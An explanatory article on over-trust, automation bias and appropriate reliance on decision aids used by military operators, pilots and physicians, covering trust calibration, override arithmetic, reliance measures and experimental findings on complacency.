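# Over-trust and predictability in automated decision aids, from military operators to physicians

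## What are over-trust, predictability and control in the use of a decision aid?

A decision aid is a system that classifies, predicts or recommends while a person makes the decision or can at least overrule the system. Air-defence crews use decision aids to tell missiles from aircraft, and physicians use them to read scans and choose drugs. The person who uses or supervises the aid is its operator, whether soldier, pilot or physician. Most of the vocabulary comes from human factors, the field that studies people at work with machines. Its researchers studied operators in cockpits and control rooms decades before hospitals bought AI software. Clinical decision support is a decision aid that advises health professionals about diagnosis or treatment.

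An emergency physician may need to find out whether a patient with a head injury is bleeding inside the skull. In a similar case in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), software analyses the CT scan, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage, and a radiologist or emergency clinician looks at the flags and the images and decides what to do. Trust is the physician's expectation that the software will help here, while the answer is still uncertain. If the software gives a low probability and the physician discharges the patient without going through the images, that is reliance, the behaviour of acting on the aid's output or leaving it unchecked. Over-trust is more trust than the aid's reliability in the situation warrants, and under-trust is less.

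Now suppose the patient does have a bleed, but the software does not flag it, and the physician, seeing no flag, misses it too. This is an omission error. In a commission error, the physician acts on wrong advice, for example by treating a harmless calcium deposit as blood because the software marked it as blood. Either error can come from automation bias, the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes call for. Whether a physician who opens one in twenty of the scans the software has cleared is complacent therefore depends on how many bleeds the software misses. An override is a decision that departs from the aid's output.

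Predictability is how well the operator can foresee what the aid will do in a given case, including when it will err. For instance, the physician might know that the software tends to miss thin bleeds close to the bone. Deskilling is the loss of the operator's ability to work without the aid. After some years of reading scans with the software, the physician may find, when the network fails, that reading without it is harder than it used to be.

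### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, sorted how people deal with automation into four categories. One of these, use, means voluntarily switching automation on or off, as when a pilot engages the autopilot for the cruise and lands by hand. Trust, mental workload and risk all influence use, but because these factors interact and people differ widely, it is hard to predict whether a given operator will switch the automation on.

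Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

Disuse is the neglect or under-use of automation. Some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost whatever benefit the controllers offered. Disuse is more commonly caused by false alarms, according to Parasuraman and Riley, often because the designer ignored the base rate, meaning how rare the dangerous condition is. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one head scan in a hundred contains a bleed, and that the software catches 95% of bleeds but wrongly flags 5% of healthy scans. Out of 10,000 scans, it will flag 95 of the 100 real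 bleeds and 495 of the 9,900 healthy scans. Only about one alarm in six is then true, although either percentage looks excellent alone, so a physician who starts to skip the alarms has a real reason to distrust them.

Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate a function without due regard for the consequences for the people who must work with it. The operator is left with whatever tasks the machine does not do. Parasuraman and Riley give the example of a train collision near Washington. Metrorail managers had ended routine manual driving, even in bad weather. In January 1996 a train ran past its station platform, continued for about 470 feet into the yard and struck a parked train, killing the operator.

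Abuse can also produce misuse and disuse, so the categories are not entirely separate. A physician who follows a wrong flag is misusing the aid, but the reason may be that a manager bought the software and then halved the time for reading each scan. Calling reliance excessive also requires some idea of how much would have been right, which the four categories don't provide.

### Trust and how well it fits

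Lee and See ask how well a person's trust matches what the automation can do. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They object to other researchers' definitions of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the vulnerable state itself, because these confuse trust with its effects. They use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In this model, trust is an attitude that can lead to reliance, which is a behaviour.

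People's trust in a decision aid doesn't always match how they use it. A physician with forty scans waiting may leave the output unchecked without trusting it much. Another may trust the software completely and still open every image because the hospital requires it. So counting how often people follow advice doesn't directly measure their trust, nor does a trust questionnaire directly measure their behavior.

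In one experiment that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a scale meant to measure a general tendency towards complacency detected 53.4% of automation failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using, but say the idea needs more investigation. A single surprising result is weak evidence, but it is a reason to be cautious about inferring a person's behaviour from their general disposition.

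What does trust rest on? Lee and See name three bases.

- *Performance* is what the automation does: its present and past operation, including its reliability. A physician who has seen the software get two hundred scans right trusts it on this basis.
- *Process* is how the automation works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. A physician might know that the software looks for patches of unusual density.
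- *Purpose* is why the designers built it, and whether the operator is using it within their intent. Software built for adult head injuries may be a poor guide to a newborn's scan.

People reason from one basis for trust to another. If the physician knows the aid's purpose, they can guess that it will perform worse on newborns, even without having seen it fail on any. They could not have inferred this from two hundred correct adult scans. Trust that rests on a single basis can also be volatile, which may help explain why operators sometimes disregard an automation failure and at other times abandon the system.

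Three measures describe the fit between trust and capability. Calibration is the overall match between them. Trust above capability is over-trust, and trust below it is under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. It is poor when a large range of capability corresponds to a small range of trust. Specificity can be functional or temporal. Functional specificity is whether trust differs between the parts and modes of a system, and temporal specificity is whether trust changes as capability changes from one moment or situation to the next.

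In an invented example, the software detects 98% of bleeds and 70% of skull fractures, and the hospital sees equal numbers of both. A physician who expects it to detect 84% of both is calibrated on average, but over-trusts it on every fracture and under-trusts it on every bleed, for lack of functional specificity. A second physician knows the software is worse at fractures but estimates 86% for bleeds and 82% for fractures, a much smaller difference than the real one, which is poor resolution. If a new scanner then makes the software less reliable for a month and neither physician's trust changes, both also lack temporal specificity. A correct average can therefore hide a good deal of over-trust, which is why the definition of over-trust refers to reliability *in the situation*.

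The scheme assumes that trust and capability are measured on the same scale. In the invented case both are percentages, but it is much less clear how to compare a trust rating of five out of seven with a 70% detection rate.

### Four stages of automation

How much harm over-trust can do depends partly on which piece of the work the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. Three kinds of aid, in typical form, fall on the stages like this:

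| Stage | Missile classifier | Image reader | Treatment recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Radar finds and follows an object | Software takes in the scan | Software collects test results and history |
| Analysing it | Software labels the object as a missile or an aircraft | Software highlights regions and gives a probability of disease | Software estimates how the patient would fare on each treatment |
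| Selecting a decision | Software proposes to fire, or selects the target itself | Physician decides | Software ranks the treatments or names one, and the physician chooses |
| Carrying it out | Operator fires, or the system fires in automatic mode | Physician acts | Physician prescribes |

The level of automation can vary a lot within a stage. The three researchers used a ten-step scale for decisions. At the bottom, the computer offers no help. At successively higher levels, it suggests one option, executes that option if the person approves, or gives the person a limited time to veto it before going ahead. At the top, the computer acts without regard to the person. The degree of automation is how much of the work the system does, from gathering information to acting.

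In automatic mode, the missile classifier acts on its own while the operator monitors it and intervenes when needed, a role called supervisory control. Crews of the US Patriot system, which shot down allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003, worked with this kind of automation. The physician using a treatment recommender has a different role, because the patient receives a recommended treatment only if the physician orders it.

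The boundaries between the table's categories are blurry. A red label reading "haemorrhage, 92%" is formally an analysis, but in a busy department it may work much like an instruction. The same CT software moves down the table if the hospital lets it sort patients by urgency on its own. Gaube and colleagues note that such fully automated triage could leave minimal human involvement.

### Understanding, predicting and changing the result

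Policies on automated decisions often call for a "human in the loop", a person who takes part before the decision has its effect. The phrase covers three abilities: understanding how the aid works, predicting its output, and changing the result in time. Writers on military AI have long distinguished at least the first two. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, treats predictability and understandability as distinct requirements. A system should do what people expect, and people should be able to understand why it does so.

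People often predict a system's behavior without understanding it. A nurse who has learned that a monitor sounds a false alarm whenever the patient coughs can predict the alarm without knowing anything about the algorithm. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 laypeople that illustrate the reverse, along with a complication. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's inner workings, a short list of weights for features such as floor area, and others saw a black box. Everyone in the main comparison saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

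In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the inner workings of the two-feature model guessed its output best. Participants shown all eight weights guessed worst, according to an analysis the researchers added afterward, even though they had the most information about how the model worked. Designers who promise an understandable system usually offer a display of its workings, which people can see without understanding.

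Two of the test apartments, however, had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. Participants who could see the model's workings were less likely to correct these mistakes than participants with the black box. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, and in a later experiment the difference nearly disappeared when a line of text pointed out the odd layout. Someone can therefore predict an aid's output and still not notice when it is wrong. The participants were laypeople pricing apartments for a small fee, so the experiments do not show how often this happens among physicians.

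An operator can foresee the result and still lack the power to change it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call this causal power and make it one of four conditions for effective oversight, along with epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation and what to do about it), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the operator's input by default. A veto window of a few seconds can be just as ineffective if judging the case takes a minute. Self-control can fail when monitoring is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Sterz and colleagues include both understanding and foresight in epistemic access, which is reasonable for a definition, but the apartment experiments are a reason to test them separately.

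A physician who receives a treatment recommendation usually has the opposite problem from the operator whose stop button does not work. The physician can reject any recommendation but may be unable to tell which one to reject. Gaube and colleagues say that the capacity to intervene requires both the understanding to recognise that action is needed and the control to carry it out. Under synergy, their most demanding standard for oversight, the person intervenes when outputs are wrong and leaves correct ones alone, so that person and system together do better than either would alone. A physician who overrode recommendations at random would be using their full authority but would introduce new errors. Gaube and colleagues also warn against arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

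Whether someone intervenes "in time" depends on which patient they are trying to protect. In their CT example, a senior radiologist audits past decisions and a safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in how well the software performs. Either might get the software retrained and prevent harm to future patients, but only someone who reads today's scan before anyone acts on it can help today's patient.

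Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires several of these abilities. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article does not separately require that they can foresee in which cases the system will err. It covers this only through the duty to enable an understanding of the system's limitations, and the participants who saw all eight weights show that seeing how a system works may do little to help people predict its behavior.

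## How can over-trust be told apart from sensible reliance?

When a physician follows wrong advice from a decision aid, the error doesn't prove that they trusted the aid too much. Suppose that a physician working alone reads 80% of a certain kind of scan correctly, that the software reads 90% correctly, and that nothing in the images or on the screen helps the physician tell which of the software's answers are wrong. If the physician always follows the software, they will be right 90% of the time. If they use their own answer instead in a random fifth of the cases, they will be right 88% of the time. So this physician does best by always following the software, even though that means accepting all of its wrong answers.

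Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an aid that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure of an answer, accepting the aid's advice is sensible, even if this turns out to be the one case in 100,000 where the aid is wrong. Fok and Weld call it outcome-graded reliance when researchers judge each acceptance by whether the advice turned out right. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the person accepts advice when the aid could be expected to do better than they would. In their example, an aid gives identical advice on two identical loan applications, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Outcome grading would require the lender to follow the advice once and reject it once, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

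Strategy grading fits the definition of over-trust, which compares trust with the aid's reliability in the situation. But it leaves open what the person should have known about the situation. Experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it is unreliable there. A physician who knows that the software does badly on newborns can't defend following it on a newborn by citing its average performance. The case is less clear for a physician who missed an error that opening the scan would have revealed, since opening every scan takes time.

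### When overriding helps

Let *a* be the probability that the aid is right, *p* the probability that the operator overrides wrong advice, and *q* the probability that the operator overrides right advice. Assume that overriding wrong advice gives the right answer, as it must when there are only two possible answers. The operator is then right after accepting right advice or overriding wrong advice:

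accuracy = *a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*p*

Always following the aid gives an accuracy of *a*. Compared with that, overriding gains (1 − *a*)*p*, the errors the operator corrects, and loses *aq*, the right answers the operator spoils. Discretion therefore beats always following only if (1 − *a*)*p* is larger than *aq*, or

*p*/*q* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the advice is right. For an aid that is right 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1, so to improve on the aid the operator must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. Suppose the aid is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. An operator with *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.05 corrects 50 errors and spoils 45 right answers, for an accuracy of 90.5%, slightly better than the aid alone. If *q* is 0.10 instead, the operator still corrects 50 errors but spoils 90 right answers, and accuracy falls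 to 86%, worse than the aid alone.

The threshold climbs steeply as the aid improves:

| Aid's accuracy (*a*) | *p*/*q* must exceed | Accuracy if *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.05 | Accuracy if *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.33 | 81.5% | 78% |
| 90% | 9 | 90.5% | 86% |
| 99% | 99 | 94.6% | 89.6% |

With the 70% aid, both operators do much better than they would by always following it. With the 99% aid, both do worse, and even an operator who caught every error would have to reject fewer than one in 99 correct recommendations to do better than always following it.

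Assuming there are only two possible answers often makes overriding look better than it is. A physician who rightly rejects the recommended drug may still pick the wrong one from the four that remain. If people who override wrong advice choose the right answer with probability *r*, the threshold rises from *a*/(1 − *a*) to *a*/[*r*(1 − *a*)]. For an aid that is right 90% of the time and *r* = 0.6, it rises from 9 to 15.

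An operator who can't tell which advice is wrong overrides right and wrong advice equally often, so *p*/*q* is 1, which is too low for any aid that is right more than half the time. Schoeffer and colleagues point out in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that people in that situation become more accurate by "blindly" following more of the advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, when they asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. The AI's advice was right 75% of the time, so the threshold was 3. Participants overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, a ratio of only 1.4, and were right about 64% of the time.

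Some participants saw only an overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation. People with the fuller display followed more of the wrong advice (65% against 56%), but they also followed more of the right advice, so they were right more often (67% against 62%). The fuller display brought them closer to the 75% they could have scored by always agreeing with the advice, but an experimenter who looked only at the wrong advice would have blamed the display for over-trust.

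*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contradiction in earlier research. People with an aid often do better than people alone but worse than the aid alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet researchers who sort the mistakes case by case find that most come from accepting wrong advice, and so report over-reliance.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a version of the override condition that uses counts. If the aid is more accurate than the person, and the person never abandons an answer on which the two agree, then the pair beats the aid alone only if right overrides outnumber wrong ones. Right overrides did not outnumber wrong ones in four of seven clinical datasets, and in all four the software was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner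 and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong aid erodes people's corrections. That may be so, but the threshold also rises with *a*, so clinicians who overrode a strong aid just as they had a weak one could fail the test without becoming less careful.

### When one error costs more than the other

Accuracy counts every error the same, and in medicine they rarely are the same. If the two errors have different costs, overriding helps only if

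*p*/*q* > *a*/(1 − *a*) × (cost of rejecting right advice ÷ cost of following wrong advice)

The head-scan software imagined earlier leaves 9,410 of 10,000 scans unflagged, and only 5 of those contain a bleed. The threshold for unflagged scans is therefore 1,881, so if only accuracy matters, the physician should almost never overrule the software. Only 95 of the 590 flagged scans contain a bleed, so the threshold for those is 0.19, and the physician would be right more often by dismissing a randomly chosen flag than by believing it.

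If a missed bleed is a thousand times as bad as an unnecessary second look, the threshold drops to about 1.9 for unflagged scans and rises to about 192 for flagged ones. It is then worth looking again at some unflagged scans even if the physician is only about twice as likely to pick out a missed bleed as a healthy scan. A physician who takes a second look after nearly every flag is relying on the software sensibly, even though five flags in six are false.

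*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treats over-reliance as a worse failure than under-reliance in health care, because someone who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose, whereas caution is usually safe. This is true when rejecting the advice is the cautious choice. But a physician who rejects a correct warning of a bleed is under-relying on the aid, and sends the patient home with an untreated bleed.

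### What the common measures count

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately and found little agreement on how to measure it. The main measures are these:

| Measure | Calculation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of following wrong advice (1 − *p*) | Wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice | Errors the person would have made anyway; the right advice they rejected |
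| Rate of rejecting right advice (*q*) | Right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | Errors that the same scepticism caught |
| Change of answer, or switch fraction | Answers changed to match the aid ÷ cases where the first answer differed from it | Whether the change was for the better |
| Weight of advice | Shift from first to final estimate ÷ distance from first estimate to the advice | Whether the advice was any good |
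| Sensitivity (*d′*) | *z*(1 − *q*) − *z*(1 − *p*) | Whether the person follows enough advice overall |
| Criterion (*c*) | −½ [*z*(1 − *q*) + *z*(1 − *p*)] | Whether the person follows the right pieces of advice |

Weight of advice applies to numerical estimates. If a physician puts a patient's risk at 20%, the aid gives 60%, and the physician settles on 30%, the weight is 10/40, or 0.25. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice.

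The rate of following wrong advice, which many experimenters call over-reliance, can include errors that people would have made without the aid. Suppose a physician never looks at the aid and is right 80% of the time on a question with two possible answers. If the physician's errors are unrelated to the aid's, the physician will still give the aid's answer in 20% of the cases where it is wrong, and these will be counted as following its advice.

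Researchers can record a person's first answer before showing the advice, then count only the cases where the advice contradicts it. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the aid is right, and relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that they keep when the aid is wrong. Both measures leave out cases where the person and the aid start with the same answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance from those cases. But leaving them out also excludes every case in which wrong advice confirmed a wrong first answer and kept the person from looking further.

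Sensitivity and criterion come from signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people tell two things apart and how readily they say yes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people who must pick out a system's bad outputs. The function *z* turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64. Higher sensitivity means the person is better at telling right advice from wrong. A negative criterion means they lean towards accepting advice, and a positive one towards rejecting it. In the worked example with the 90% aid, the helpful operator has a sensitivity of 1.64 and the harmful one 1.28.

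Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied these two measures to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. When the AI contradicted people's first answers, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong. These averages give a sensitivity of about 0.4 and a criterion of about +0.6, which means people could barely tell good advice from bad and were reluctant to change their answers. Because the AI was right in most of the disagreements, they would have done better by always taking its advice. These results are hard to reconcile with a general tendency to over-trust, though an average over ten tasks can easily hide over-trust in some of them.

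The best value of the criterion *c* depends on the aid's accuracy and the consequences of each kind of error, so no value of *c* by itself shows over-trust. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and measure the shortfall in payoffs. They divide this shortfall into the loss from following the aid too often or too seldom and the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

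In an invented example, a physician and an aid disagree on 200 scans. The physician is right on 40 of the 50 blurred scans, and the aid is right on 130 of the 150 sharp ones. The ideal decision-maker sides with the physician on the blurred scans and with the aid on the sharp ones, and so follows the aid in 75% of the disagreements and gets 170 right. A real physician who follows the aid at the same rate, but on randomly chosen scans, can expect to get 120 right, fewer than the 140 from always following the aid. By Guo and colleagues' definition, this physician neither over-relies nor under-relies, because the overall rate matches the ideal. But a single overall rate can't show that the physician follows the aid far too often on the blurred scans.

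### How the design of an experiment affects the answer

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave a first answer before they saw the advice. This lets researchers see whether the advice changed anyone's mind, but it also makes participants examine the evidence and commit to an answer before they can rely on the aid. Researchers may therefore find little automation bias in people who would show a lot of it on the ward, where the aid's flag is already on the screen when they open the scan. Giving the advice at the start is closer to such work, but then researchers can't tell in any single case whether the person followed the aid or reached the same answer independently.

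A control group without the aid helps separate over-trust from mistakes people would have made anyway. If 30% of physicians misread a scan when the software is wrong about it, and 20% misread the same scan with no software, the wrong advice accounts for about ten of the thirty percentage points. Both groups need to read the same cases, because people often misread the cases that an aid gets wrong. Berger and colleagues looked at cases where the AI was wrong and one person had disagreed with it. A second person who had not seen the advice still chose the AI's wrong answer 53% of the time. Without a control group, all of those answers could be mistaken for over-trust.

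Experimenters also plant far more errors than a good aid would make, because a participant who judges 100 cases with a 99% accurate aid sees only about one piece of wrong advice, too few to estimate *p*. Mishra and colleagues made a quarter of their advice wrong. But the error rate affects how much people rely on an aid. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 participants a diagram-drawing AI tool that erred 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and participants used it less when they saw more errors. It would therefore be a mistake to measure *p* and *q* with an aid that is wrong a quarter of the time and put them into the formula for one that is wrong once in a hundred cases. People will probably check the better aid less, so such experiments may understate how much of its wrong advice they would follow.

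Most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review tested novices, and about a third used a simulated AI. Few followed people's reliance over time, although a physician may use the same software for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found the same gap in randomised trials. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with possible changes in people's behaviour as they use an aid.

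Wang and Baiocchi define four effects of an aid at a given time. In a hypothetical trial, physicians who have never had the aid are right on 80% of cases in the sixth month, and those who first receive it that month are right on 88%. The immediate effect is therefore +8 points, and it is the only one of the four that a one-session experiment would measure. Physicians who have had the aid throughout are right on 84%, 4 points below the first-time users, so the habituation effect is −4. The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, +4. Physicians who lose the aid that month are right on 77%, 3 points below those who never had it, so the skilling effect is −3, a sign of deskilling.

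Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure all four. The trial randomly assigns some physicians to have the aid throughout and some never to have it, while others start or stop at staggered times. This design estimates the global effect less precisely, because physicians who have started late or stopped early no longer help to estimate it. Wang and Baiocchi accept that a plain two-group trial may be the better choice when few physicians are available.

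Another common design randomizes, case by case, whether the physician sees the aid. It yields a lot of data from a few physicians, but it gives a biased estimate of the global effect if each use of the aid steadily changes how well they decide later. A physician who sees the aid on half of their cases has had less exposure than one who sees it on all of them. Once the aid has changed how that physician works, their unassisted cases also no longer show how they would decide if they had never used it.

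Even a well-measured habituation effect doesn't show which habit has formed. Take again the operator with a 90% accurate aid who overrides half of the wrong advice (*p*) and 5% of the right advice (*q*), and so is right 90.5% of the time. If they gradually stop checking, *p* might fall to 10% and *q* to 1%, and accuracy would be 90.1%. If they instead grow tired of the aid and reject more of both its right and wrong advice, *p* might rise to 64% and *q* to 7%, which would also give 90.1%. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which has happened. Recording *p* and *q* over time would show it more directly, provided the trial contains enough wrong advice to measure *p*.

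## Why do people stop checking an aid that is usually right?

Most checks of a good aid turn out to be unnecessary. In the invented head-scan example, a physician who opened every unflagged scan would read 1,882 of them for every bleed found. At a minute per scan, that is about 31 hours. Some decline in checking is therefore sensible. But in experiments people also skip checks that take only a glance at a gauge, which is harder to justify.

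### Trust learned from a run of successes

Every correct output gives the operator a little more reason to expect the next one to be correct. The inference is sound, but it reveals little about rare errors. Software that is wrong on 1.5% of scans still has about a one-in-twenty chance of getting 200 in a row right, so a physician who has seen 200 correct results can't rule out that error rate. Physicians also don't hear about every mistake. If the software and the physician both miss a thin bleed, the case looks like a success until the patient returns for care, perhaps at another hospital.

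*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed either high or low for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant-reliability group were catching substantially fewer of the routine's failures than those in the variable-reliability group.

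Repeated success doesn't fully explain this, because some of the people whose aid had constant reliability had one that failed often. Perhaps people stop checking when an aid behaves the same way for a long time, and start again when its reliability changes. This may happen without their forming any conscious opinion of the aid. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer model, based on simple learning networks, that reproduces both complacency and the effect of variable reliability. That makes an explanation from basic learning plausible, though a model can fit the known findings without working the way people do.

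### Attention moved to other tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh also tested people who only had to monitor the system. These participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This suggests that people missed failures because the tracking and the fuel also needed their attention, not because the failures were hard to see. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and concluded that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention.

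Giving less attention to whatever needs it least is reasonable. An emergency physician with forty scans waiting and a patient in shock should check the software less than on a quiet night. A low detection rate therefore doesn't prove complacency, because extra checks might have harmed the other tasks more than they helped this one. In the 1993 experiment, people with the variable routine had the same other tasks and still caught more of the failures, so better monitoring was possible, though their tracking or fuel management may have suffered.

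### Watching for rare events

People who watch for a rare signal over a long period detect fewer signals as time passes. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and they have found it in people guarding computer networks against intruders, running semi-automated trains and supervising industrial processes. Monitoring an automated aid is monotonous and requires sustained attention to errors that hardly ever happen. Improving the aid makes those errors rarer still, which makes sustained attention harder.

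Boredom may still impair monitoring when operators have no other work, even though participants in the 1993 experiment monitored efficiently under that condition. Their sessions lasted only half an hour, and they met failures repeatedly, as participants do in most laboratory experiments. An operator on a night shift may meet one failure in a month, or only one ever if the aid is nearly perfect. People often miss the first failure and do better on later ones, so the average over a session probably overstates how well they would detect the first.

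### The effort of checking and correcting

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

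| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid helped overall. But a student who always obeyed it would have got 88 events right, so the students added almost nothing of their own, even though the same screen showed instruments that were never wrong. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

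The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its accuracy. In a questionnaire afterwards, they estimated on average that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. A run of successes can't easily explain this combination, though students who remembered being caught out may have rated the aid lower in hindsight. Competition for attention doesn't fully explain the over-reliance either. Students with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it and rated the whole job as equally difficult, so any attention they saved on the gauges did not visibly improve anything else.

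Skitka's explanation is that most people take the path of least mental effort. Following an instruction on the screen is easier than reading the gauges. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics: Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a related trial in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters reminded them beforehand that, besides the warning message, they had five other indicators of an engine fire. When a false fire warning appeared, virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet in a questionnaire after the flight, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

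Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) found that pilots describing decisions they had made without checking an aid were likely to "remember" cues that they expected but that had not been there. Some of them may have sincerely believed that they had checked, so laziness is not the only possible explanation.

If effort is the main obstacle, people with a reason to make the effort should show less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) provides some support for this. Nine of the studies it covers reported automation bias and four did not. All four that reported no bias tested experts on tasks that matched their own work, whereas five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Where experts on realistic tasks did show the bias, it was much weaker. However, the studies differ in many other ways, and the airline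 pilots are a clear exception, since they were professionals using familiar displays.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers that varied the effort needed to report a wrong figure. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse-gas emissions "according to the AI", and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

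Participants who had to enter the right figure accepted more of the wrong suggestions, but also more of the correct ones, so their accuracy did not suffer. It was slightly higher, 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have shifted people's criterion towards accepting advice without making them worse at telling good advice from bad. A hospital that requires a written reason for rejecting a warning, but not for accepting one, should expect staff to reject fewer warnings, both false and true.

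Participants in this experiment caught 82% of the errors in which the researchers had garbled a number, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules. They probably couldn't have recognised many of the wrong figures they accepted, however hard they looked. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they can't say how many of the errors the suggestions caused. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, though at 75 pence it may have been too small to matter.

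The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half, but this had no measurable effect on how they judged the remaining seven. This is some evidence against the idea that people quickly learn how far to trust an aid, although three examples are few, and anyone who overlooked the early errors could not have learned from them. Participants' existing views of AI predicted their judgements better. About 1,200 participants had answered questions about those views a week earlier, and those who viewed AI more favourably later accepted more of the wrong figures.

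### Responsibility shared with the machine

People tend to work less hard, and even clap and cheer less loudly, in a group than alone. Psychologists call this social loafing. Skitka and her co-authors suggest that an operator may treat the computer as another member of the team and do less as a result, or may feel less responsible for a task that the computer shares. They also suggest that people may defer to the computer as an authority because it seems smarter than they are. This last suggestion fits poorly with their own study, in which the students knew that the gauges were always right and rated the aid well below its true reliability.

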